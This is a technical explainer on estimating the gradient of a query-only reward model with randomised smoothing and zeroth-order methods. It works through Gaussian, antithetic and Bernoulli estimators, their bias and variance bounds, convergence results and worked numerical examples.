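# Estimating the gradient of a reward model from queries alone: randomised smoothing and zeroth-order methods

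## What it means to estimate a gradient from queries

Zeroth-order optimisation tries to maximise or minimise a function using only its values, without the slopes that first-order methods use. *Derivative-free optimization methods* (Larson, Menickelly and Wild, 2019) mentions an early example, a 1952 calculation on the MANIAC computer in which Fermi and Metropolis fitted six unknowns by changing them and watching the result. The same approach can be used on reward models, which score the outputs of AI systems, when someone can request scores but cannot look inside the model.

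### Reward models

A reward model is a function r, usually a trained neural network, that assigns a number to an output, with higher numbers for better outputs. Developers train one because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the usual method. Annotators, or another AI system, read a prompt with two answers and choose one. The developer adds a small layer to a language model that turns its internal representation of the text into a single number, then trains the network so that the chosen answer gets a higher number than the rejected one.

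A formula known as the Bradley–Terry model connects numbers to choices. For answers a and b to the same prompt,

P(a preferred to b) = exp(r(a)) / [exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b)))].

Equal scores mean an even chance. With a lead of one point, a wins about 73% of the time, and with a lead of two points, about 88%. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to the annotator's choice, averaged over all pairs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that this is logistic regression on reward differences. The reward model in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training reasoning models, is typical. It is a 72-billion-parameter language model with a linear layer on top, and its developers trained it for a single pass over the preference data because longer training gave worse results.

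The formula uses only differences between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so adding any function of the prompt alone to r leaves those differences unchanged. Such a shift doesn't affect the gradient of r with respect to the answer, but it can change the gradient with respect to the prompt, which the comparisons therefore leave undetermined.

The other, more troublesome feature is that the training loss depends only on differences in reward between a finite set of answers and has no term for the gradient. A network could rank every training pair correctly and still have a gradient that points in an arbitrary direction between those answers. An accurate estimate of the gradient of r therefore describes the network, but doesn't establish whether that gradient points towards what people prefer.

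### The gradient, and what a query gives in its place

The gradient of r at a point x is the vector of its partial derivatives, one for each coordinate of x. It points in the direction in which r rises fastest, and its length is the steepness of the rise. If the code and weights of a neural network are available, a computer can obtain the whole vector by working backwards through the calculation, which is called backpropagation. Nesterov (2011) states in *Random gradient-free minimization of convex functions* that this takes at most four times as much computation as evaluating the function once, whatever the number of coordinates. Based on his experiments, he recommends gradient-free methods only where writing the gradient code is too much work or impossible. Backpropagation is therefore the better choice for anyone who holds the weights of a reward model and can differentiate whatever lies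 between the model and the thing to be changed.

Backpropagation is impossible when a reward model can only be queried. The model may sit behind a company's interface, or it may be a pipeline with steps that have no derivative. Some replies to a query are more informative than others. The most informative is the raw score, to many decimal places. Some systems return a rounded score instead. The generative reward models in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), for example, write a critique of an answer and then produce a score from it, and a written score is often a whole number on a short scale. A rounded score is piecewise constant, so its exact gradient is zero almost everywhere. The least informative reply is a bare preference. Lambert reproduces a widely used prompt that asks a language model to finish with a verdict for assistant A, for assistant B or for a tie, which gives at most the sign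 of the difference in quality, but not its size.

### Who needs the gradient, and where

Most training on human preferences does without it. In policy-gradient training, the standard method, the language model (the "policy") writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the update to the policy's weights is proportional to

(score, usually minus a baseline) × (gradient of the log-probability of that answer).

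The gradient in this product is the policy's, which the developer can compute because they own the policy, so the reward model only has to provide a score. Best-of-N sampling, which draws N outputs and keeps the one with the highest score, needs no gradient at all.

The gradient of the reward is useful for steering a single output while the generator's weights stay fixed, or for tuning a prompt made of continuous vectors instead of words. It is also useful in training when backpropagation through the policy is unavailable or takes too much memory. In each case, the choice of which quantity to adjust determines its number of coordinates, d.

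| Place | Typical d | Use |
|---|---|---|
| The output x | 786,432 for a colour image of 512 × 512 pixels | Changing a continuous output directly |
| The latent noise z, from which a generator G makes x = G(z) | 16,384 for an array of 4 × 64 × 64 numbers | Steering a generator without retraining it |
| Hidden states or prompt vectors | Thousands per token | Steering or prompting a language model |
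| The policy's weights | Millions to billions | Training |

Text is missing from the first row because words are discrete and can't be changed by a small amount, so a language model has to be perturbed at a stage before its output words. In the second row, the method depends on whether G is open. If G is open and only r is closed, one can estimate the gradient at x and backpropagate it through G to z. If both are closed, one treats r(G(z)) as a single function and perturbs z.

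### Why d + 1 queries are too many

The standard way to approximate a gradient from values is to change one coordinate at a time. We query r at x, query it again after adding a small step h to the first coordinate, and divide the difference by h. Repeating this for each of the d coordinates gives the finite-difference gradient. This takes d + 1 queries, or 2d for the more accurate version that steps both ways. It is the best choice for three or four coordinates, but with 16,384 it takes 16,385 queries before the first update to x. For a policy with a billion weights, at a tenth of a second per query, a single gradient would take more than three years.

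Random directions get round this by nudging everything at once. Spall (1998), in *An Overview of the Simultaneous Perturbation Method for Efficient Optimization*, describes a version in which a vector u of random numbers perturbs all coordinates together and two measurements suffice, whatever the dimension. The ith component of the estimate is

[r(x + μu) − r(x − μu)] / (2μuᵢ),

where μ, the smoothing radius, sets the size of the nudge. It looks odd that one difference should yield d slopes. Suppose that every uᵢ is +1 or −1 with equal chance, and write gⱼ for the true slope in coordinate j. For small μ the difference, divided by 2μ, is close to the sum of all the terms gⱼuⱼ. Dividing by uᵢ leaves gᵢ plus a remainder in which every other slope carries a random sign. Those signs are as often positive as negative, so the remainder averages to zero over many draws and gᵢ is left. In a single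 draw the remainder is all there, and it can be much larger than gᵢ.

Spall's best example is timing the traffic signals of a road network by experiment. Engineers would need days of data for every change, so the work would take years or decades if they altered one signal at a time, but only several months if they altered all of them at once.

### Bias, variance and a small example

The toy reward r(x₁, x₂) = x₁² + 3x₂ has true gradient (2, 3) at the point (1, 0).

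Coordinate-wise differences with a step of 0.1 give (1.21 − 1)/0.1 = 2.1 for the first slope and exactly 3 for the second. The procedure is deterministic, so repeating it gives the same error of 0.1 in the first slope. An error that remains in the average over all repetitions is called bias. Here it comes from curvature, because the slope in x₁ changes over the step. The smoothness constant L bounds that change and is defined as the smallest number such that moving the input by a distance t changes the gradient by at most L times t. For this function the gradient is (2x₁, 3), so L is 2. The error of a one-sided difference with step h is at most Lh/2, which here is 0.1, exactly the error in the first slope.

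We can also estimate the gradient using one random direction u, whose entries are each +1 or −1, by comparing r(x + μu) with r(x), again with a radius μ of 0.1. The four possible directions are equally likely.

| Direction u | Estimate | Squared distance from (2, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| (+1, +1) | (5.1, 5.1) | 14.02 |
| (+1, −1) | (−0.9, 0.9) | 12.82 |
| (−1, +1) | (−1.1, 1.1) | 13.22 |
| (−1, −1) | (4.9, 4.9) | 12.02 |

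The four estimates average to exactly (2, 3), so the bias is zero, but each estimate is far from the true gradient. The curvature cancels because this function is quadratic; in general some bias remains. The variance is the average squared distance of an estimate from its own mean, here 13.02. The mean squared error (MSE) is the average squared distance from the true gradient, which equals the squared bias plus the variance. It is 0.01 for the coordinate-wise method and 13.02 for one random direction.

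Averaging over K independent directions divides the variance by K, so the random method needs about 1,300 directions to match what the coordinate-wise method achieves with three queries. The comparison does not improve in higher dimensions. Almost all of the 13.02 is the squared length of the gradient, 2² + 3², and for sign vectors in d dimensions this part grows to d − 1 times the squared length. Random directions are therefore an inefficient way to measure one gradient accurately. They are useful for optimisation because an optimiser takes many steps and does not need each estimate to be accurate. Errors with an average of zero largely cancel over these steps, and the optimiser can take its first step after two queries instead of d + 1.

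Rounding distorts the estimate most when the step is small. If the toy reward were rounded to one decimal place, a step of 0.01 in x₁ would compare 1.0201 with 1, which both round to 1.0, so the estimated slope would be zero. A step of 0.03 would give 3.3. For this reason, Larson and colleagues add a second term to the bound, twice the largest error in a score, divided by the step. The total therefore grows when the step is too long or too short.

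### From Matyas to Nesterov and Spokoiny

By 1952 Kiefer and Wolfowitz had supplied a finite-difference method for noisy measurements, in which the number of function evaluations per step grows in proportion to the number of parameters. In 1965 Matyas proposed a cruder method that doesn't estimate a gradient. It draws a random point near the current one and moves there if the new point is better. Katkovnik and Kulchitsky returned to estimating gradients in 1972 with smoothed functionals. *Smoothed Functional Algorithms for Stochastic Optimization using q-Gaussian Distributions* (Ghoshdastidar, Dukkipati and Bhatnagar, 2013) explains that this approach replaces a badly behaved function with its average over random perturbations around each point, because the gradient of that average can be computed from function values. Spall's simultaneous perturbation followed in *Multivariate stochastic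 approximation using a simultaneous perturbation gradient approximation* (1992). The field still lacked a clear account of how the number of evaluations needed depends on dimension. Nesterov gave one in his 2011 preprint, and Nesterov and Spokoiny (2017) published the journal version under the same title. Larson and colleagues call the method "Nesterov random search" but note that the idea behind it is much older.

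Optimisation researchers call the averaging step randomised smoothing. *Gradient-Free Methods for Non-Smooth Convex Stochastic Optimization with Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2023), for example, averages a function with kinks over a small ball to make it differentiable. Randomised smoothing is also the name of a method for certifying classifiers, which averages a classifier's answers over noisy copies of an input to guarantee that no small change to the input can alter the label.

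Nesterov's main result is that random directions need at most about d times as many steps as a method with true gradients. The coordinate-wise method takes fewer steps but uses d + 1 queries for each, so the worst-case totals are of the same order. According to *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (Gasnikov, Gornov and colleagues, 2026), no method that sees only function values can avoid the factor of d for smooth convex (bowl-shaped) functions, even with exact values, over a wide range of target accuracies. Reward models are not convex, so the theorem is at best a guide to them. Results in practice have also been better than the worst case. MeZO, which fine-tunes language models by randomly perturbing their weights, works with d around a billion, where a factor of d would make it impractical. Gasnikov and colleagues offer the hypothesis that only a much smaller "effective" dimension matters,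 because the function curves appreciably in few directions.

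## Building the Gaussian smoothing estimator and measuring its error

The directions in the small example had entries of +1 or −1. In the standard theory, the entries of the direction u are instead independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. With this choice, the average of the estimate is exactly the gradient of the smoothed reward r_μ at any radius μ. The error then consists of the smoothing bias, which is the gap between the gradients of r_μ and r, and the sampling variance, which comes from using finitely many directions.

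### Moving the derivative onto the Gaussian

The smoothed reward is the average score in a cloud of points around x,

r_μ(x) = E[r(x + μu)],

where E stands for the average over u. The cloud is wider than μ suggests. The squared length ‖u‖² is a sum of d squares that each average 1, so in high dimensions ‖u‖ is close to √d and nearly every query lands at a distance of about μ√d from x. With μ = 0.01 and latent noise of 16,384 coordinates, that distance is 1.28.

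To differentiate r_μ, first write the average as an integral over the queried point y = x + μu. This point has a Gaussian density centred on x,

p(y − x) = (2πμ²)^(−d/2) exp(−‖y − x‖² / 2μ²), so that r_μ(x) = ∫ r(y) p(y − x) dy.

Now x appears only in the density. The factor r(y) is just the score at a fixed point y, and it doesn't change when x moves. The derivative therefore acts on p alone, where it has a closed form:

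∇ₓ p(y − x) = p(y − x) (y − x)/μ².

Putting this into the integral and replacing y − x by μu gives the smoothing identity,

∇r_μ(x) = E[r(x + μu) u] / μ.

The derivation never differentiates r, so the reward may have kinks or jumps, provided it doesn't grow so fast that the integrals diverge. The right-hand side contains only scores and random vectors that we drew ourselves, so we can estimate it by querying r. The formula weights each displacement u by the score at the point it leads to. Since the displacements average to zero, a constant reward gives a weighted average of zero, and a nonzero average reflects how the score varies with direction.

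### Three estimators with the same mean

Dropping the average from the identity leaves the one-point estimator. Two others subtract a second score from the first.

| Estimator | Formula for one direction | Queries for K directions |
|---|---|---|
| One-point | r(x + μu) u / μ | K |
| Forward-difference | [r(x + μu) − r(x)] u / μ | K + 1 |
| Antithetic | [r(x + μu) − r(x − μu)] u / (2μ) | 2K |

All three estimators average to ∇r_μ(x). The forward-difference form subtracts r(x)u/μ, which averages to zero because r(x) is constant and u has mean zero. In the antithetic form, −r(x − μu)u has the same average as r(x + μu)u because u and −u are equally likely, so half their sum also has that average.

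Work on fine-tuning language models usually starts from the antithetic form. *Elucidating Subspace Perturbation in Zeroth-Order Optimization* (Park, Yun and colleagues, 2025) and *ENGINE* (Ouyang, Chi and colleagues, 2026) both note that the mean of this estimator is the gradient of the smoothed loss. Park and colleagues call it SPSA, after Spall's simultaneous perturbation, but Spall's formula divides by uᵢ where this one multiplies. The two operations agree when every entry is +1 or −1, but only multiplication works for Gaussian entries, because some uᵢ fall so close to zero that the quotient has no well-defined mean.

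A reward with one coordinate shows the three forms side by side. Take r(x) = x³ at x = 1, where the true slope is 3, with μ = 0.1. Expanding (1 + 0.1u)³ gives

- antithetic: 3u² + 0.01u⁴
- forward-difference: 3u² + 0.3u³ + 0.01u⁴
- one-point: 10u + 3u² + 0.3u³ + 0.01u⁴.

| Draw u | Antithetic | Forward-difference | One-point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 5.79 |
| −0.5 | 0.75 | 0.71 | −4.29 |
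| 1.5 | 6.80 | 7.81 | 22.81 |
| −1.5 | 6.80 | 5.79 | −9.21 |

The extra terms, 10u and 0.3u³, change sign with u and average to zero. The averages of u² and u⁴ are 1 and 3, so all three estimators have mean 3 + 0.03 = 3.03. This is the slope of the smoothed reward x³ + 3μ²x, and the smoothing bias is 0.03.

### Two bounds on the smoothing bias

The three forms have the same mean and therefore the same bias. For coordinate-wise differences, stepping both ways removes the leading error. But with Gaussian directions, that error already averages to zero in the forward-difference form because a direction and its opposite are equally likely, so the antithetic form improves only the variance.

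For a differentiable reward with smoothness constant L, the derivative can also stay on r, which gives ∇r_μ(x) = E[∇r(x + μu)]. The smoothed gradient is thus the average of the true gradients over the cloud. Each of those gradients differs from ∇r(x) by at most L times the distance μ‖u‖, and ‖u‖ averages at most √d. Therefore

‖∇r_μ(x) − ∇r(x)‖ ≤ μL√d.

Berahas, Cao and colleagues (2019) give this proof in *A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Gradient Approximations in Derivative-Free Optimization*.

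The older and more familiar bound is larger. Nesterov starts from the forward-difference form and subtracts its linear part, leaving an error in the score of at most Lμ²‖u‖²/2. He divides by μ, multiplies by the length of u and averages. The result contains the average of ‖u‖³, which is at most (d + 3)^(3/2), so

‖∇r_μ(x) − ∇r(x)‖ ≤ μL(d + 3)^(3/2)/2.

Both bounds are correct. The second is loose because it adds up the lengths of errors that point in different directions and mostly cancel. At d = 1000, L = 1 and μ = 0.01, it allows a bias of about 159, while the direct bound allows 0.32. The ratio is roughly d/2, so the second bound gets looser as the dimension grows.

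The direct bound can be tightened by at most a factor of about two. For r(x) = x₁‖x‖, which has L = 2, the true gradient at the origin is zero, but the smoothed gradient there has norm about μ√d, half of what the bound permits. Any bound that uses only L must therefore include the factor √d.

Choosing μ from a loose bound makes it smaller than necessary. For a bias of at most 0.1 with d = 1000 and L = 1, the direct bound gives μ = 0.0032, while the older one gives μ = 0.0000063, about 500 times smaller. The estimator divides any rounding error or noise in the scores by μ, so the smaller value makes that error about 500 times larger. The older bound is still common in later work. *A New One-Point Residual-Feedback Oracle For Black-Box Learning and Control* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) quotes it without the factor of ½.

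The true bias is often well below both bounds. If r is quadratic, its gradient at x + μu is the gradient at x plus a fixed matrix times μu. The second term averages to zero, so smoothing only adds a constant to the reward and the bias is zero at every radius. Bias comes from changes in curvature. If M bounds how fast the matrix of second derivatives changes, carrying the same argument one order further shows that the bias is at most μ²Md/2. Berahas and colleagues state this bound without the ½, and Nesterov's version is μ²M(d + 4)²/6. The cubic has M = 6, so at μ = 0.1 μ²Md/2 is 0.03, exactly the bias found above. Halving μ cuts each of these bounds to a quarter.

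### Why the one-point form explodes

The three estimators differ greatly in variance. For a linear reward, with gradient g, the calculation is exact. The forward-difference and antithetic estimates both reduce to (g·u)u, where g·u is the sum of the products gᵢuᵢ. Rotating the coordinates doesn't change a Gaussian, so we can let g point along the first axis. The average squared length of the estimate is then

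‖g‖² E[u₁²(u₁² + u₂² + … + u_d²)] = ‖g‖² (3 + (d − 1)) = (d + 2)‖g‖²,

where the 3 is the average of u₁⁴. Subtracting the squared length of the mean, ‖g‖², leaves a variance of (d + 1)‖g‖² for one direction and (d + 1)‖g‖²/K for K directions. Berahas and colleagues derive the same expression, and Gao and Sener (2022), in *Generalizing Gaussian Smoothing for Random Search*, obtain it for general smooth functions as μ goes to zero.

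For the one-point form the reward itself stays in the formula. Its estimate is r(x)u/μ + (g·u)u, and the variance becomes

d r(x)²/μ² + (d + 1)‖g‖².

For a reward of 5, a radius μ of 0.01, 100 coordinates and a gradient of length 1, the first term is 100 × 25 / 0.0001 = 25,000,000 and the second is 101. A typical one-point estimate has length 5,000, compared with 1 for the true gradient. The average of about 250,000 one-point estimates would have the same variance as a single two-point estimate. Shrinking μ to reduce the bias increases the variance, since the first term grows as 1/μ².

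The variance of the one-point estimator depends on any constant added to the reward. This is a particular problem for a reward model trained on comparisons, because the constant in its scores is arbitrary. The two-point estimators cancel the constant as long as the perturbation leaves the prompt unchanged.

Policy-gradient training subtracts a baseline from the score for the same reason. Any number that doesn't depend on u can serve as the baseline without changing the mean. Ouyang and colleagues adopt a version that subtracts the average of all K scores and divides by K − 1 instead of K, because each score also appears in its own baseline. This requires K queries and no separate query at x. Zhang and colleagues subtract the score from the previous step:

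[r(x_t + μu_t) − r(x_{t−1} + μu_{t−1})] u_t / μ.

This estimator uses one new query per step and has the right mean, because u_t is independent of all earlier steps. For smooth convex functions, the paper's order-of-magnitude counts of the steps needed to come within ε of the optimum are d²/ε³ for the plain one-point form, d³/ε^1.5 for this estimator and d/ε for two points. With d = 1000 and ε = 0.01, the first two both come to 10¹², against 10⁵ for two points, so saving one query per step means taking far more steps in high dimensions. The method suits systems that change between queries. With a fixed reward model, both queries can be made to the same function, so the two-point forms are the better choice.

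### Forward-difference or antithetic?

For a linear reward the forward-difference form is cheaper, because its K directions share the query at x. Curvature can reverse the comparison. With r(x) = ‖x‖²/2, for which L = 1, the forward-difference estimate is

(g·u)u + (μ/2)‖u‖²u.

The second term averages to zero, so it adds no bias, but it adds μ²d(d + 2)(d + 4)/4 to the variance. At d = 1000 and μ = 0.01 this is about 25,000, whereas the slope contributes 1,001 if the gradient has length 1. In the antithetic form the second term cancels within each pair, and the variance stays at 1,001. The antithetic form needs twice as many queries per direction, but it is still about 13 times as efficient here. The advantage disappears when μ is well below 2‖g‖/(Ld), which is 0.002 in this example.

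This quadratic is a severe case because it curves equally in every direction. The difference would be smaller for a reward that curves in only a few directions. But users rarely know a reward model's curvature before querying it, and the antithetic form protects against curvature with at most twice as many queries.

Neither form makes one direction a good measurement of the gradient. The squared distance of (g·u)u from g is

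‖g‖² + (g·u)²(‖u‖² − 2),

so whenever ‖u‖² exceeds 2 the estimate is no closer to the gradient than the zero vector would be. Berahas and colleagues observed this in 10,000 trials on a linear function with d = 32: with a single direction the error was never smaller than the gradient itself. With 128 directions, four times the dimension, it fell below half the gradient's length in only about half of the trials. The variance formula predicts as much, since the square root of 33/128 is 0.51. They conclude that random directions offer no advantage over coordinate-wise differences in standard methods that need an accurate gradient at each step, such as line search, which tries several step lengths along the estimated direction.

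Even so, the inner product of g with the estimate (g·u)u is (g·u)², which is never negative. For a small enough μ, a two-point estimate therefore almost never points in a direction that decreases the reward, even when it approximates g poorly.

### The algorithm

The procedure below raises a queried reward with the antithetic form. The step size η sets how far x moves along each estimate.

```
Input: starting point x, queried reward r, radius μ,
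       number of directions K, step size η, number of steps T

repeat T times:
    g ← zero vector of length d
    repeat K times:
        draw u: d independent normal numbers, mean 0, variance 1
        a ← r(x + μu)
        b ← r(x − μu)
        g ← g + (a − b) u / (2μK)
    x ← x + ηg
return x
```

The run takes 2KT queries. The forward-difference form queries r(x) once before the inner loop, uses that score in place of b, and divides by μK instead of 2μK.

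A short calculation gives the step size for K = 1 and explains the factor of d in the theory. If r has smoothness constant L, a step ηĝ along an estimate ĝ raises the reward by at least

η g·ĝ − (L/2)η²‖ĝ‖².

With ĝ = (g·u)u, the average of g·ĝ is ‖g‖² and the average of ‖ĝ‖² is (d + 2)‖g‖². The best step size is therefore η = 1/(L(d + 2)), which guarantees an average gain of ‖g‖²/(2L(d + 2)). The true gradient allows a step size of 1/L and guarantees a gain of ‖g‖²/(2L), which is d + 2 times larger. The estimate points the right way on average, but it is about √d times too long, so the optimiser has to use a smaller step size to avoid overshooting.

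### What convergence theory promises

Nesterov's step size is slightly more cautious, 1/(4(d + 4)L). For a concave reward (a single hill) whose top lies at a distance R from the starting point, he proves that the forward-difference method with K = 1 falls short of the maximum, on average over the first N + 1 points, by at most

4(d + 4)LR²/(N + 1) + 9μ²(d + 4)²L/25.

The first term shrinks as the run continues, but only a smaller μ reduces the second. Coming within 0.01 of the maximum with d = 1000 and L = 1 requires a μ of about 0.0001, according to the formula.

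Nesterov's experiments closely match the prediction. On a standard hard quadratic, at the tightest accuracy he reports for the simple method, gradient descent took 7,654 steps and the random method took about 31,055 blocks of d steps each. He attributes this factor of four to the 4 in his step size. The random method used exact directional derivatives in that run, and replacing them with finite differences at μ = 0.0000089 changed the count to 31,058 blocks. The small radius did no harm in this test because the computer evaluated the function almost exactly.

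The guarantee is weaker without concavity. With μ of order ε/(dL), a number of steps of order d/ε² brings the average squared gradient norm along the run down to ε². At least one point on the run is then nearly flat, but it could be a local peak, a saddle or a plateau. This μ is on the same scale as ‖g‖/(Ld), the radius at which curvature begins to dominate the forward-difference variance, so keeping μ this small limits both that variance and the bias.

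These proofs rely on the estimate being an unbiased gradient of r_μ. In *On the Convergence of SGD with Biased Gradients*, Ajalloeian and Stich (2020) allow the bias to be any vector of length up to ζ. Their bound on the average squared gradient has a term that falls with the number of steps, a term that shrinks with the step size, and a floor of ζ² that remains however many steps are taken and however small they are. They prove that no smaller floor is possible in general, and they give an example in which the method fails altogether. The function to be minimised is |x| away from the origin, and the estimator always subtracts 2 from the slope. For x above 1, the true slope is 1 but the estimate is −1, so the minimiser moves to the right forever.

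Gaussian smoothing can't fail in this way, because its bias comes from following the gradient of the smoothed reward r_μ instead of the gradient of r. Nesterov shows that r_μ and r differ by at most μ²Ld/2 at any point. If r_μ rises between two points, r must therefore rise by at least the same amount minus μ²Ld. With d = 1000, L = 1 and μ = 0.01, the deducted term is 0.1, so r rises whenever r_μ rises by more than 0.1.

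Ajalloeian and Stich use Nesterov's loose bias bound when they apply their general theory to Gaussian smoothing. In the same example, this bound gives a floor of about 25,000 for the squared gradient, which guarantees nothing if gradients have length 1. The direct bound gives a floor of 0.1. Ajalloeian and Stich also measured the floor on a function of ten variables and found that it grows as μ², as their theory predicts. But that function is quadratic, so its smoothing bias is zero, and the floor must come from the curvature term in the variance of their forward-difference estimator. An antithetic estimator would have had no such floor, because its two scores are equal at the minimum.

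Gao and Sener's guarantee depends directly on the mean squared error. If the bias never exceeds a fraction B of the gradient's length, with B below ½, then after T steps of size 1/(L√T) the average squared gradient is at most

(MSE + 4ΔL) / ((1 − 2B)√T),

where Δ bounds the size of the reward. They use this result to justify choosing the distribution of u that gives the smallest MSE. The condition on B is hardest to meet near a peak, where the gradient shrinks while the bias may not. In the running example the direct bound on the bias is 0.32, which guarantees the condition only while the gradient is longer than 0.63. Beyond that point a smaller radius is needed to keep the guarantee.

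Park and colleagues also require the radius μ to shrink in proportion to 1/√(dT), where d is the dimension and T is the planned number of steps. For a billion weights and 20,000 steps, with the remaining constants set to one, μ is about 0.0000002. If a weight near 0.1 is stored as a 16-bit number, a change that small is lost to rounding.

All these results describe averages over the random directions, and a single run can do worse. *High-Probability Guarantees for Random Zeroth-Order Gradient Descent on Smooth Functions* (2026) bounds the total error that a finite radius causes over a single run of gradient descent with Gaussian directions. The bound holds with any chosen probability below one. *High-Probability Last-Iterate Guarantees for Two-Point Gaussian Zeroth-Order Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) proves a matching bound for the stochastic version.

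## Choosing the distribution of the random perturbations

The directions u do not have to be Gaussian. For a small radius, each two-point estimate is close to (g·u)u, where g is the gradient, and this averages to g whenever the coordinates of u are uncorrelated, with mean 0 and variance 1. Many distributions meet these conditions, but they differ in sampling variance, in what they estimate at a finite radius and in how long u takes to draw. In high dimensions the variance hardly depends on the choice, unless the distribution uses some knowledge of the gradient.

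### Three kinds of generalised Gaussian smoothing

The phrase "generalised Gaussian smoothing" can refer to at least three constructions, which do not all estimate the same thing.

Gao and Sener keep the same estimator but allow the coordinates of u to be drawn independently from any one distribution with mean zero. If that distribution has variance σ², the estimate converges to σ²g as the radius shrinks, so it converges to the gradient g only when σ² is 1.

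The q-Gaussian family changes the estimator as well. Ghoshdastidar, Dukkipati and Bhatnagar (2012), in *q-Gaussian based Smoothed Functional Algorithms for Stochastic Optimization*, borrowed it from statistical physics, and their 2013 paper gives the form used here. The density of u is proportional to ρ(u)^(1/(1−q)), with

ρ(u) = 1 − (1 − q)‖u‖²/(d + 2 − dq),

and is zero where ρ(u) is negative. As q approaches 1 this becomes the Gaussian. Smaller values of q confine u to a ball, and larger values give heavy tails. The coordinates are uncorrelated but not independent. Moving the derivative onto the density, as in the Gaussian case, gives

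∇r_μ(x) = 2 E[r(x + μu) u/ρ(u)] / (μ(d + 2 − dq)),

where r_μ is now the average reward over a q-Gaussian cloud. The factor 1/ρ(u) corrects for the shape of the density, so the estimate has exactly the right mean for this smoothed reward at any radius, and Ghoshdastidar and colleagues prove that it tends to the true gradient as μ goes to zero. The 2012 version converges only to a multiple of the gradient. It also allowed q up to 3, which is right for a single coordinate, while in d dimensions q must stay below 1 + 2/d. With d = 1000 every heavy-tailed member of the family lies between 1 and 1.002, which makes q awkward to tune.

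The 2012 paper tested one-point estimates on a simulated network of two queues with four parameters. At a radius of 0.25, the average final distance from the optimum was 2.19 with q = 0.7 and 2.77 with Gaussian smoothing. Smoothing with q = 0.9 did better than Gaussian smoothing at five of eight radii. These gains are hard to attribute to the shape of the distribution, because Ghoshdastidar and colleagues tried 14 values of q and their algorithm omits a scaling factor that depends on q, so changing q also changed the effective step size.

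In the exponential-power, or generalised Gaussian, family, the coordinates are independent and each has a density proportional to exp(−|uᵢ/a|^p). The Laplace distribution has p = 1 and the Gaussian p = 2, and the density approaches a uniform one as p grows. With a chosen to make the variance 1, this is a special case of Gao and Sener's construction, and the usual estimator converges to g. To get the exact gradient of the smoothed reward at a finite radius, one must again replace u by a vector derived from the density. Among distributions with independent coordinates, only the Gaussian needs no such replacement. For Laplace coordinates, each entry of that vector is √2 times the sign of uᵢ, so the vector's squared length is always 2d. For a linear reward, the estimate then has an average squared length of 2d‖g‖², about twice the Gaussian figure.

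### The error when the coordinates are independent

Gao and Sener choose among distributions by their MSE in the limit of a small radius. Only the variance σ² and the kurtosis k matter. The kurtosis is the average of uᵢ⁴ divided by σ⁴, and it is large for distributions with occasional extreme values. One estimate is (g·u)u, with mean σ²g, so the squared bias is (σ² − 1)²‖g‖². Its average squared length is

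E[(g·u)²‖u‖²] = Σᵢ gᵢ² (kσ⁴ + (d − 1)σ⁴) = σ⁴(d + k − 1)‖g‖².

The term kσ⁴ comes from multiplying uᵢ² by itself, and the other d − 1 terms from multiplying it by the square of another coordinate. Products that contain some coordinate only once average to zero. Subtracting the squared length of the mean, σ⁴‖g‖², leaves the variance, which averaging over K directions divides by K:

MSE = [(σ² − 1)² + σ⁴(d + k − 2)/K] ‖g‖².

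If the score also depends on a random prompt, there is a further term proportional to 1/(KN), where K is the number of directions and N is the number of prompts per direction. For a fixed number of queries, it is then best to use one fresh prompt per direction and as many directions as possible.

When σ² = 1, the MSE falls as the kurtosis falls. The lowest possible kurtosis is 1, which is reached when each coordinate is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Gao and Sener call this choice Bernoulli smoothing, and the distribution is called the Rademacher distribution in other papers. The two-sided estimator with these perturbations is the same as Spall's simultaneous perturbation.

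The table gives the MSE as a multiple of ‖g‖² for d = 1000 and K = 100.

| Coordinate of u | Variance σ² | Kurtosis k | MSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | 1 | 6 | 10.04 |
| Gaussian | 1 | 3 | 10.01 |
| Uniform | 1 | 1.8 | 10.00 |
| Bernoulli | 1 | 1 | 9.99 |
| Gaussian with shrinkage | 0.091 | 3 | 0.909 |
| Bernoulli with shrinkage | 0.091 | 1 | 0.909 |

Replacing Gaussian perturbations with Bernoulli ones changes the factor d + 1 to d − 1, which lowers the MSE by 0.2%. Sampling two more directions would lower it by more. In two dimensions, the same replacement cuts the variance from 3‖g‖² to ‖g‖², but coordinate-wise differences are better in that case.

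The effect is also small in most experiments. On a linear regression with 100 coefficients, Gao and Sener found no statistically significant difference in MSE between the two. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Zeroth-Order Optimization*, compared how zeroth-order and true-gradient updates changed the outputs of a small image classifier with 29,624 weights. The gap between the updates closed as K grew, and the curves for Gaussian and Bernoulli directions were almost indistinguishable. The exception is Gao and Sener's control tasks, in which a simulated robot learns to walk or to move an arm. In most of these tasks, policies trained with Bernoulli directions learned faster and earned more reward. The formula predicts no visible gap for policies with hundreds of parameters, and the advantage may have other causes, since each curve averages only five random seeds and a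 coarse grid search set the radius and step size.

Bernoulli directions have a drawback at a finite radius. Gao and Sener left open whether their estimate is the gradient of some smoothed reward, and a small example shows that in general it isn't. For r(x₁, x₂) = x₁³x₂ the average estimate is

((3x₁² + μ²)x₂, x₁³ + 3μ²x₁).

If this vector were the gradient of a function, the derivative of its first entry with respect to x₂ would equal the derivative of its second with respect to x₁, but these are 3x₁² + μ² and 3x₁² + 3μ². For directions with kurtosis k, the first derivative becomes 3x₁² + kμ², so the two agree only when k = 3, as for a Gaussian. With Bernoulli directions, we therefore cannot assume that an optimiser climbs a slightly blurred version of the reward, and must rely on the bias being small.

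*Distributed Zeroth-Order Optimization with Rademacher Perturbations and Momentum Gradient Tracking* (2026) bounds that bias by μLd^1.5/2. This bound is loose for the same reason as Nesterov's, and measuring the error along one fixed direction before averaging tightens it to μLd/2. In practice, the bias is often no worse than with Gaussian perturbations. For x³ at x = 1 with μ = 0.1, it is 0.01 with Rademacher perturbations and 0.03 with Gaussian ones.

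### Shrinkage and the step size

The last two rows of the table look like a great improvement. They come from treating σ² as a free choice. For Gaussian coordinates the MSE is quadratic in σ², with its minimum at

σ² = K/(K + d + 1), where MSE = (d + 1)‖g‖²/(K + d + 1).

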